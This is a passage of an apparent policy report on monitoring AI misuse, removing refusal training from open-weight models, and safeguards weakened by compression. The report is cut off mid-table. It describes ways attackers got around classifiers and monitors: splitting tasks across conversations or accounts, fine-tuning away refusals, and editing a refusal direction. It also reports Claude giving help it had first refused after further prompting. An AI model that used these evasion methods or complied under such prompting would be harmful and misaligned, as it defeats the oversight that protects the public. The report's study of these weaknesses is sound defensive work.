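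Providers check requests with classifiers, small models trained to recognize a kind of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A filter on a phone might have blocked the same request, but nobody would have investigated.

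A provider can also warn users, close their accounts and pass evidence to the authorities. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. Banned users often come back. One operator in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

An open-weight model on a phone runs without an account, so its developer cannot stop misuse by banning the user. An app store can remove the app, but weights already downloaded keep working. The same limit applies to larger local systems. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work, but the ban did not affect the finished platform because it ran on local models.

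When a provider fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix with their next request. The provider can also retire a model. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, a researcher who had been using it to plan bird flu experiments had to switch to another model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot recall them or ensure that users adopt a corrected version. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a harmful model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

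Apple and Google can still fix their system models through updates, but they have trouble finding out what to fix. Anthropic reviewed Chinese security officials' Claude accounts and found that Claude had refused to write a report on suppressing dissent but had given similar help after further prompting. Anthropic is using that finding to train its models. A phone maker that never sees users' requests would learn of a similar failure only from its own tests, outside researchers or complaints.

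Monitoring also lets a provider estimate how common misuse is. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That comparison requires data on both ordinary and harmful use, and it counts only the scams the company recognizes. For open-weight models on phones, download figures show how many times people downloaded the weights, but not what they did with them. Surveys and police investigations can uncover cases of misuse without showing what share of all use they represent.

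### A task split into harmless-looking requests

Checking requests one at a time fails when none of them looks harmful. Someone building a phishing kit (tools for tricking people into giving up their passwords) might ask for a login page in one conversation, a password-reset email in another and help with a link in a third. A web developer could have an honest reason for each request.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether models are more likely to help with a harmful task when it is split into parts. They asked nine models to produce a phishing kit and to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and counted an attempt as successful if the model supplied at least half of the items on a checklist. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one request, 26% when its parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a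 fresh conversation. Each figure is an average over 360 runs. Splitting the task made little difference for some models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The proposed defense tracks what each user has obtained rather than what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. The software then records each conversation as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each component the user obtained, and combines the rows into a single inventory.

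Suppose a phishing kit has four components. If three conversations yield 1000, 0010 and 0001, the inventory is 1011, or three of the four. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of any attack's components. Components are never removed from the inventory, so a user can't hide them among hundreds of innocent conversations. Isak and Dressman found that adding innocent conversations weakened a detector that kept only a compressed summary of past conversations.

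The provider also has to notice the pattern in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email. It defines a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a conversation in which nothing harmful had happened yet, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

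Pramod and colleagues' benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks that users split into three to thirteen requests each. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling these conversations from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But all 17 monitor versions tested were poor at raising the first alarm within the harm window. A late alarm can still lead to a ban or help the provider recognize the next attempt. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so real conversations may be easier or harder to judge.

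Magnet's inventory tracks one user ID, so an attacker can avoid it by using many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. OpenAI's automated search for cyber abuse still found the activity. The company banned the accounts, without publishing how many there were, and worked with the site hosting the malware to remove it. Samples had already appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, so the malware was probably in circulation, though OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

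Nobody can search for such patterns among requests that never leave people's phones. A phone could keep its own record, but it would cover only that device, and a user who controls the software could erase it.

### What two providers noticed and missed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists several ways a provider's investigation can start: automated detection, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Two cases from 2026 illustrate what investigators can learn and how much may already have happened by the time they act.

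In the first case, Anthropic found an Iranian developer building spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. The developer used free Claude accounts in 16 organizations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The developer then broke the projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions, where Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently.

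Anthropic has not explained how it first noticed these accounts. It banned them, used the findings to improve its safeguards and shared information with companies and public bodies. By then Claude had helped build a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, and had helped design tools for stealing mailboxes. Anthropic saw the developer build and test these tools but did not see them used against victims, so it could not tell how much harm they caused.

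The second case involved only one account. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched public platforms and found a rare hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, mostly on posts that hardly anyone had seen.

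OpenAI banned the account but has not published how it detected it. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. Other reports from the same user described Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the claim shows that a provider can learn of local use when someone mentions it to a monitored model.

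Sometimes the provider learns of an operation from someone else. Anthropic discovered one account after a tip from a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa. The account's owner was using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast such content daily. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a separate political campaign in Kenya. These reports come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that their monitoring works, and outsiders can check only the parts that left public traces. No one can tell from these reports how many operations the companies never found.

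### Servers that keep no logs and apps that report home

A company can run a model on its servers and still know little about how people use it. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers after processing them. The provider can still run automatic checks while handling a request, close the account, or replace the model. But it can't review past conversations when a new suspicion arises or compare new requests with earlier ones.

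The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its users' content. Its developers also used ordinary accounts, where they discussed how to keep Claude's refusals from bothering their customers. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic now argues that access to its models' most powerful biological abilities should require some data retention and checks on who the user is.

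With private server inference, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a company has even less to investigate, but it can still replace the model at any time.

Conversely, a local model can be monitored if the app running it uploads the user's conversations, or only those a filter has flagged. The app's maker can then look for patterns, close accounts and count misuse almost as well as a cloud provider, as long as the phone goes online and the user doesn't alter the app. If the model is open-weight, the user can also avoid monitoring by loading the weights into an app that uploads nothing.

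### What monitoring costs

The records that help a company catch a spy also contain other users' private information. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. When Anthropic investigated, it found sensitive information about Moonshot's customers, who did not know that Anthropic was receiving their messages. The investigation exposed Moonshot's conduct, but it also meant that a second company was examining those customers' data.

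Monitoring can draw attention to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not claim that the researchers in its biological case studies intended harm, and it left out their names because identifying them might harm them.

False alarms are hard to avoid because misuse is rare. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful and that a monitor catches 90 of them. At a 10% false alarm rate, it would also flag 99,990 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, and about one alarm in 12 would be correct. A provider that wants to avoid punishing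 innocent users then needs people to read the flagged conversations, which further reduces privacy.

Monitoring can harm people it flags by mistake. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's automated system flagged the photographs as abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

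Companies can also lose control of the records they keep. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order exempted customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September, but in November the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A model that runs entirely on a phone leaves no such records with a provider, though the phone may keep its own history.

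### Scanning on the phone and reporting outward

The phone itself could restore monitoring by examining what people do and reporting suspicious cases to a company or the authorities. Apple designed such a system for photographs in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse before they reached iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, without inspecting everyone's pictures on its servers.

An algorithm called NeuralHash would have turned each photograph into a short code that stayed the same if someone resized or slightly edited the picture. The phone would have compared this code with a list derived from images that child-protection organizations had already identified, then uploaded the photograph with an encrypted record of the result. The phone's owner could not have read these records, and Apple could have decrypted the matching ones only once an account had about 30. An employee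 would then have checked the matches and, if they were genuine, closed the account and reported it to the US clearinghouse for such cases.

The threshold of 30 matches was meant to protect people from chance errors. Apple assumed that at most one innocent photograph in a million would match. Someone with 100,000 innocent photographs could then expect at most 0.1 false matches, far below the threshold. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

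That reasoning covers accidental matches but not deliberate attacks. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

Fourteen computer security researchers raised broader objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that users could not verify what was on the list, and that a government could press Apple to add political images. Once phones had software for searching private files, only a policy decision would limit the search to photographs being uploaded to iCloud. They also argued that attackers could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it or to trigger false alarms against others.

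Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it defended the decision with an argument similar to the researchers', warning that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for other kinds. It kept a separate feature that detects nudity in children's messages and warns the child but does not report to Apple.

The idea returned to European politics in 2025, when Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the European Union and proposed letting authorities require messaging services to scan images and links on users' devices before encryption. Denmark dropped the requirement in October after Germany declined to support it, and in November member states agreed on a position that left scanning voluntary. The proposal concerned messages between people, not requests to AI models.

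Apple's method would work less well for AI requests. It looked for copies of known images, but people can phrase a harmful request in too many ways to list. The phone would need a classifier to judge new text and pictures, and classifiers make far more mistakes than matching known images does. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a person who made 10,000 of them a year could expect ten false flags. A threshold high enough to ignore those false flags would also miss someone who needed only a few harmful answers.

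Such a scanner would also cover everyone who uses the phone's built-in model, while someone with an altered open-weight copy could avoid it by running the copy in an app without the scanner. To catch that person, the operating system would have to inspect the models and data inside other apps, the kind of expansion the security researchers warned about. Even then, the person could run the same weights on a laptop without the scanner.

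## Refusal training and its removal from copied weights

When no provider reviews what users ask, a local model's main safeguard is its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add this tendency late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. Someone with the weights can remove it through further training, at little cost and with little loss of the model's abilities, then share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves.

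### How a model learns to decline

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training then makes it an assistant that follows instructions, and developers usually teach it to refuse during this stage. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists what Google wants its models to avoid: material on child sexual abuse, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. For the previous generation, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as two methods of steering a model away from such content.

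In supervised fine-tuning, the desired answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The training software measures how far the model is from giving it:

loss = −log p(desired answer | request)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats this over many examples. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 when the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, raising the probability of a refusal makes a harmful answer less likely. The calculation does not require the model to lose the information that the harmful answer would contain.

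In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on an earlier family of its cloud models, describes two sources for the score: a model trained on people's preferences and a language model that grades answers against written rules. Developers can score a refusal highly when the request is harmful and poorly when it is harmless.

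A few hundred examples of refusals can greatly increase how often a model declines unsafe requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that mixed refusals into the general instruction data used to fine-tune small open models. Averaged over four tests, one model declined 38% of unsafe requests when trained without refusals, 82% with 100 refusals, and 91% with 500. The share of harmless requests it wrongly refused also rose, from 9% with none to 34% with 500.

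One version of the same experiment trained the model only on answers, without the requests they belonged to. Adding 500 refusals still raised its refusal rate for unsafe requests from 39% to 62%. The examples could not have taught the model which requests to refuse, so it presumably relied on a distinction between harmful and harmless text that it had learned in pretraining.

### What the training leaves in place

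Most of a model's knowledge appears to survive post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training. They gave a model a true statement ("Paris is in France") and a matching false one ("Seattle is in France"). They then copied the model's internal signals from the true statement into its processing of the false one, one position at a time. Where this shifted the model's output from "false" toward "true", the copied signals carried the relevant knowledge.

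The resulting maps were almost identical for the original and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on each of seven sets of statements. Signals from the original model also worked in the post-trained one, but the internal pattern associated with refusal differed between the two. These experiments mostly concerned simple facts about cities, numbers and translations. Any hazardous knowledge in the training data probably survives post-training in the same way, but Du and colleagues did not test that.

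Refusal training also seems to have most of its effect on the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models differed most from those of their counterparts without safety training over the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training tends to continue safely if its answer begins with "I cannot", because text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions. Post-training can therefore make a model appear safe largely by changing how its answers start.

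*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety testing, accepts that some refusal behavior is localized in particular models but warns against treating all of a model's safety as an added filter. Du and colleagues found that post-training also creates new representations of knowledge, which supports that caution.

### Unwilling and unable

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it was trained to refuse or because it cannot produce a correct answer. Removing its refusals makes the answer available only in the first case. In the second, the model gives a wrong answer and states it confidently.

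A low harmfulness score doesn't show whether a model is unable to help or refuses to. Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, scored low on *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crimes under US law. The researchers checked whether it was too weak to give detailed answers. It refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the method used to get around its safeguards. When a method worked, the model gave structured answers about as specific as those of larger models, so refusals explained most of its low score. Specific answers can still be wrong, so the comparison is better evidence of the model's willingness to help than of how useful its help would be.

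Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, makes the same distinction in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). His team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Two publicly downloadable models whose safety training had been removed by third parties complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These rates measure willingness, and Hadley notes that removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. A modified copy may therefore agree to more requests than the original but carry out some of them less well.

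A developer can remove a model's refusals before release and measure what the altered version can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss open-weight models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Hadley says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published an attempt to remove its own guardrails. OpenAI's test is at least a partial exception, though it mainly measured what the altered models could do, and Hadley also wants to know how hard the guardrails are to remove.

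Lack of ability remains an important limit on phone models. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, does poorly on difficult medical questions, and removing its refusals would not give it the knowledge it lacks. This limit weakens as compression and storage techniques let phones run more capable models.

### Why someone with the weights can undo it

Someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which the desired answer complies with the request. The loss formula is the same whatever the desired answer is, so this training makes the model more likely to comply.

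Removing a model's refusals takes much less effort than the original safety training. The developer had to teach the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests across many subjects without refusing too often. Someone removing the refusals only has to make the model answer, and most of the knowledge it will use is already in the weights.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives several explanations of why post-training is fragile. Besides the concentration of refusal in the first few tokens, it cites research suggesting that a small fraction of a model's artificial neurons is critical to safety and that a single direction in its internal signals can control refusal. Someone with the weights can weaken such a signal directly, without training the model on new examples. Safety training also uses far less text than pretraining, and one theory predicts that further training more easily disturbs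 what a model learned from the smaller set, so the model drifts back toward its behavior before safety training.

Under any of these explanations, some models could be harder to change than others. Hadley reports that direct editing becomes harder as models grow, with uncertain results at the largest scale. Models small enough to run on phones are among the easier ones to edit.

### The findings of 2023 and 2024

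Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 harmful examples largely removed the safeguards of Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough and cost less than $0.20. To measure the effect, they wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 to 5.

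The altered models also complied with harmful requests unlike those in the examples. Qi and colleagues estimated that developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe. The researchers also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken refusals, though to a lesser extent.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested whether refusal training could be removed from a larger model and whether the model would lose its abilities. With less than $200 and a single graphics processor, they altered a model with 70 billion weights, then the most capable version of Llama 2. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered version refused five. Scores on two tests of general ability barely changed, going from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to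 0.83. The researchers did not publish the altered weights or their training examples.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimated that the computing time needed to remove refusal training had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. It also pointed out that a person could save the change as a file of less than 100 MB, which anyone with the same model could add to their own copy without repeating the computation.

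These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their prices and times are out of date, but the weakness has persisted. Hadley reports that people have removed the guardrails from large open models within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. As of July 2026, nobody had publicly established whether the newest and largest open models resist such changes better.

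An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a report that draws on more than 100 experts, said that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks, and that technical protections remained immature. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, that the use of open-weight models is harder to monitor, and that their release cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the safeguards as relatively easy to remove and calls for tests that include deliberately retraining models for harmful purposes.

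Open weights let researchers with little money study and adapt models that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and let outsiders look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

### Most users only need to download

Bengio and colleagues also observe that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. However, a user without the skill can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

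*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models and cybercrime, found 11,598 models without their usual restrictions among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. People had downloaded each one an average of 15,461 times, which implies about 179 million downloads in total. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for all audiences.

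Downloads do not equal users, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times, and some people never run the models they download. The average also hides large differences between models, since the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads. Still, the total is far too large for everyone to be altering their own model.

### The census of 2026

The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census that the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. It covers models and datasets that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with applications on the code-sharing site GitHub.

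For the Hugging Face count, the researchers searched with 43 terms that strongly suggested the removal of safeguards and 12 more that did so only in context. Some of the terms were in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers also collected everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that each hold a model or a dataset. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30.3% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 fell into four groups:

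| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges with other models | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards or other harmful training | 178 | 1% |

In this count, an original is a model whose publisher deliberately weakened its safety behavior, and a compressed redistribution is a smaller copy of an original, usually in a format that is easier to run. There were about 2.4 compressed redistributions for every original.

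The people who modify models and the people who redistribute them are mostly different. The census identified at least 1,055 accounts that published originals and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies. Of the accounts that published originals, 61% published only one, and only 24% also published compressed copies. Redistribution was far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies. The largest had published 2,905 and ran a public system, with about 3,000 discussions, where people could request smaller versions of models.

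Modification has also become easier. Before November 2025, it generally required some knowledge of a model's internal structure, but a new program then reduced it to a single command. Output rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month afterward, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. By the first quarter of 2026, the program accounted for 54% of new originals.

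### Why compressed copies matter for phones

An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is too much for most phones, but only 4 GB at 4 bits. The same compression shrinks a 3-billion-weight model from 6 GB to 1.5 GB. Either compressed model could fit in the roughly 6 GB that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves for a model, with some space for working data. Once a redistributor has compressed a model, people who download it don't have to compress it themselves or have a computer that can hold the original.

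Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of all entries in the census. 10a Labs describes this size range as convenient for laptops and consumer graphics processors. One community had published 218 compressed copies for Apple's own chips. Many altered models are therefore about the right size for a phone, but 10a Labs did not count how many copies ran on phones.

Copying also makes altered models harder to withdraw. Others made about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 originals, so deleting the originals would leave those copies online. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies of these models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many it found. Because redistribution is so concentrated, removing the largest accounts would affect more copies than pursuing the many people who each published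 one original.

### Applications that use modified models

For the GitHub count, 10a Labs searched for the names of modified models, descriptions of applications and topic labels, again including Chinese and Japanese terms. It found 44,705 candidate repositories and classified 1,643 of them as applications that used a modified model, recommended one or selected one by default.

General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The researchers classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware, or to exploit the lack of safeguards. They classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The classification describes an application's purpose and does not show that anyone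 committed a crime with it.

Convenience seems to matter more to application developers than the number of modified models available. The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the single-command program existed and coincided with improvements to a popular registry of ready-to-run models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that registry, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing does not prove that the registry caused the growth, but the pattern is consistent with most people choosing whatever is easiest to install.

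Some users do not need to install a modified model to use one. The code of 110 applications referred to Telegram, a messaging service where a developer can offer a modified model as a chatbot. Such a bot runs on someone else's computer, so this is not local use, but it shows that using a modified model can take much less skill than making one.

### What the census could miss or miscount

The census relied on a single pass by one language model, and nobody checked a sample by hand to measure the model's error rate. The classification also depended heavily on names and descriptions. 10a Labs did not test whether each model complied with harmful requests. It cites an earlier study of 8,608 similar repositories in which the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled as unrestricted may still refuse some requests.

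Several repositories may contain the same weights in different formats, and the census did not count unique sets of weights. The repository count therefore overstates the variety of models available, although the duplicates make those models easy to obtain.

Other limits make the count too low. It omits private collections, direct downloads and the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and 12,360 is best read as an approximate size for the visible part of the ecosystem. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a different method, covered a different period and also found more than 10,000. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, so modified models are a small share of what people publish there.

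### The objection from fine-tuning services

Closed models can also lose their refusals if a company lets customers fine-tune them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that limiting the release of weights therefore does not address the underlying weakness. The evidence from GPT-3.5 Turbo supports part of this argument. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also describes how researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples.

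To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains the model on its own servers and keeps the weights. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect an attempt to remove refusal training this way and revoke access, whereas the publisher of open weights can do neither.

They are too confident about detection. OpenAI has screened fine-tuning data for explicitly harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Qi and colleagues expected providers to keep improving their screening and attackers to keep making their data look more innocent in response. Gomes is right that closed models also need protection against harmful fine-tuning.

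Even when the screening fails, the provider can still test the altered model before the customer uses it, filter its answers, review how the customer uses it and close the account. The altered weights never leave the provider's servers, so a banned user who returns under another name has to upload the examples and pay for the training again. Nobody else can download the weights, compress them for a phone or publish them under a new name.

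## How compression, fine-tuning and added vision weaken safeguards by accident

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A developer may compress a model to fit a phone, fine-tune it to operate an app, or train it to understand images. All three change the weights that produce the model's refusals, so the copy on the phone is no longer the model that someone tested for safety. The developer may not notice that the safeguards are weaker, because the copy still does the job they wanted.

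Published tests of how compression, fine-tuning and added vision affect safeguards have found anything from no effect to a large one. Many of these tests used too few prompts, or changed too many things at once, to show how large the effect usually is.

### How rounding can change a refusal

Quantization rounds each weight. In a simple version,

rounded weight = S × round(weight ÷ S)

where S is the shared scale factor. Imagine a tiny model that opens its answer with either a refusal or an agreement, whichever has the higher score, and that each score is the sum of two weights. The refusal weights are 0.34 and 0.24, which add up to 0.58. The agreement weights are 0.26 and 0.27, which add up to 0.53, so the model refuses. With S = 0.1, the refusal weights become 0.3 and 0.2 and the agreement weights both become 0.3. The scores are now 0.5 and 0.6, and the model agrees.

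Rounding could turn an agreement into a refusal as easily as the reverse, and it makes no difference when one score is far ahead, so this alone gives no reason to expect compressed models to be less safe on average. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. It argues that the rounding errors in successive layers usually cancel out, but an attacker's prompt can push the internal signals in the same direction as the errors until the answer changes. If that is right, compression would help jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, more than it helps plain harmful requests.

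Pruning, a form of compression that deletes weights, may also weaken safeguards. Pruning software often removes the weights closest to zero or those that contribute least to predicting ordinary text. Refusals are a tiny part of such text, so the software can delete weights that support them while the model remains fluent.

### Mixed results at 4 bits

Huang and colleagues gave ten harmful prompts to small open models before and after 4-bit compression. In *MOMAT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Meta's older Llama 2, storing the weights in 4 bits and the internal signals in 8. They used AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two standard collections of harmful requests. They reported percentages, which fit the collections' usual sizes of 520 and 100 prompts. The table counts the prompts that got past each model's refusals.

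| Model | Prompts | Got through before compression | Got through after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 520 | 146 (28.1%) | 169 (32.5%) |
| Llama 2 7B, MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama 2 13B, AdvBench | 520 | 47 (9.0%) | 43 (8.3%) |
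| Llama 2 13B, MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 21 | 19 |

The table omits a sixth model that Huang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 3B, because the copy they listed as full-precision was already a 4-bit version.

Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini refused only 20% of the prompts at full precision and 30% at 4 bits. Its guardrails were already weak before compression, though Huang and colleagues present this as a case of compression disabling them. No model's result changed by more than one prompt. Across the five models, 11 of 50 attempts succeeded before compression and 10 afterward.

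Ten prompts are also too few to show that a model is safe. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Granite 4.1 3B refused all ten, which Huang and colleagues describe as perfect resistance. A model that complies with one harmful request in ten would still refuse ten in a row about 35% of the time.

The Llama 2 results come from more prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that the 7-billion-weight model has too little spare capacity to absorb rounding errors, while the 13-billion-weight model has enough. If so, compression would be a greater risk on phones, which tend to run small models. But the increase on AdvBench was 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 if the two runs are treated as independent, so chance could explain it. The conclusion is also based on only two models, both from 2023, and the even smaller models that Huang and colleagues tested did not weaken consistently. Li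 and colleagues later give 28.1% and 25% as rates for the compressed 7-billion-weight model, but their comparison lists these as the rates before compression.

The choice of model mattered much more than compression did. In the same study, a compressed Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 68.2% of the AdvBench prompts, about twice the rate of the compressed Llama 2 7B.

The compression format may matter too. Chimeraforge's *technical report 142*, which is unsigned, compares three common 4-bit formats and finds that two, AWQ and GPTQ, weakened refusals much more than the third, a GGUF format called Q4_K_M. It also compares 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures moved together for some models and in opposite directions for others. If so, a good quality score after compression is no evidence that the model still refuses as it did before.

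All of these results are for models compressed to about 4 bits per weight. Phones can now run models compressed to close to one bit per weight, which requires far coarser rounding.

### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for the same effect in models that people had published on Hugging Face. They studied two model families small enough for phones, comparing eight derivatives in the family built on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four in the family built on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with the original model in each family.

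The researchers used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts and reserved about 40% of the prompts for the final scores. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every measure.

| Measure | Llama original | Llama derivatives, mean | Qwen original | Qwen derivatives, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
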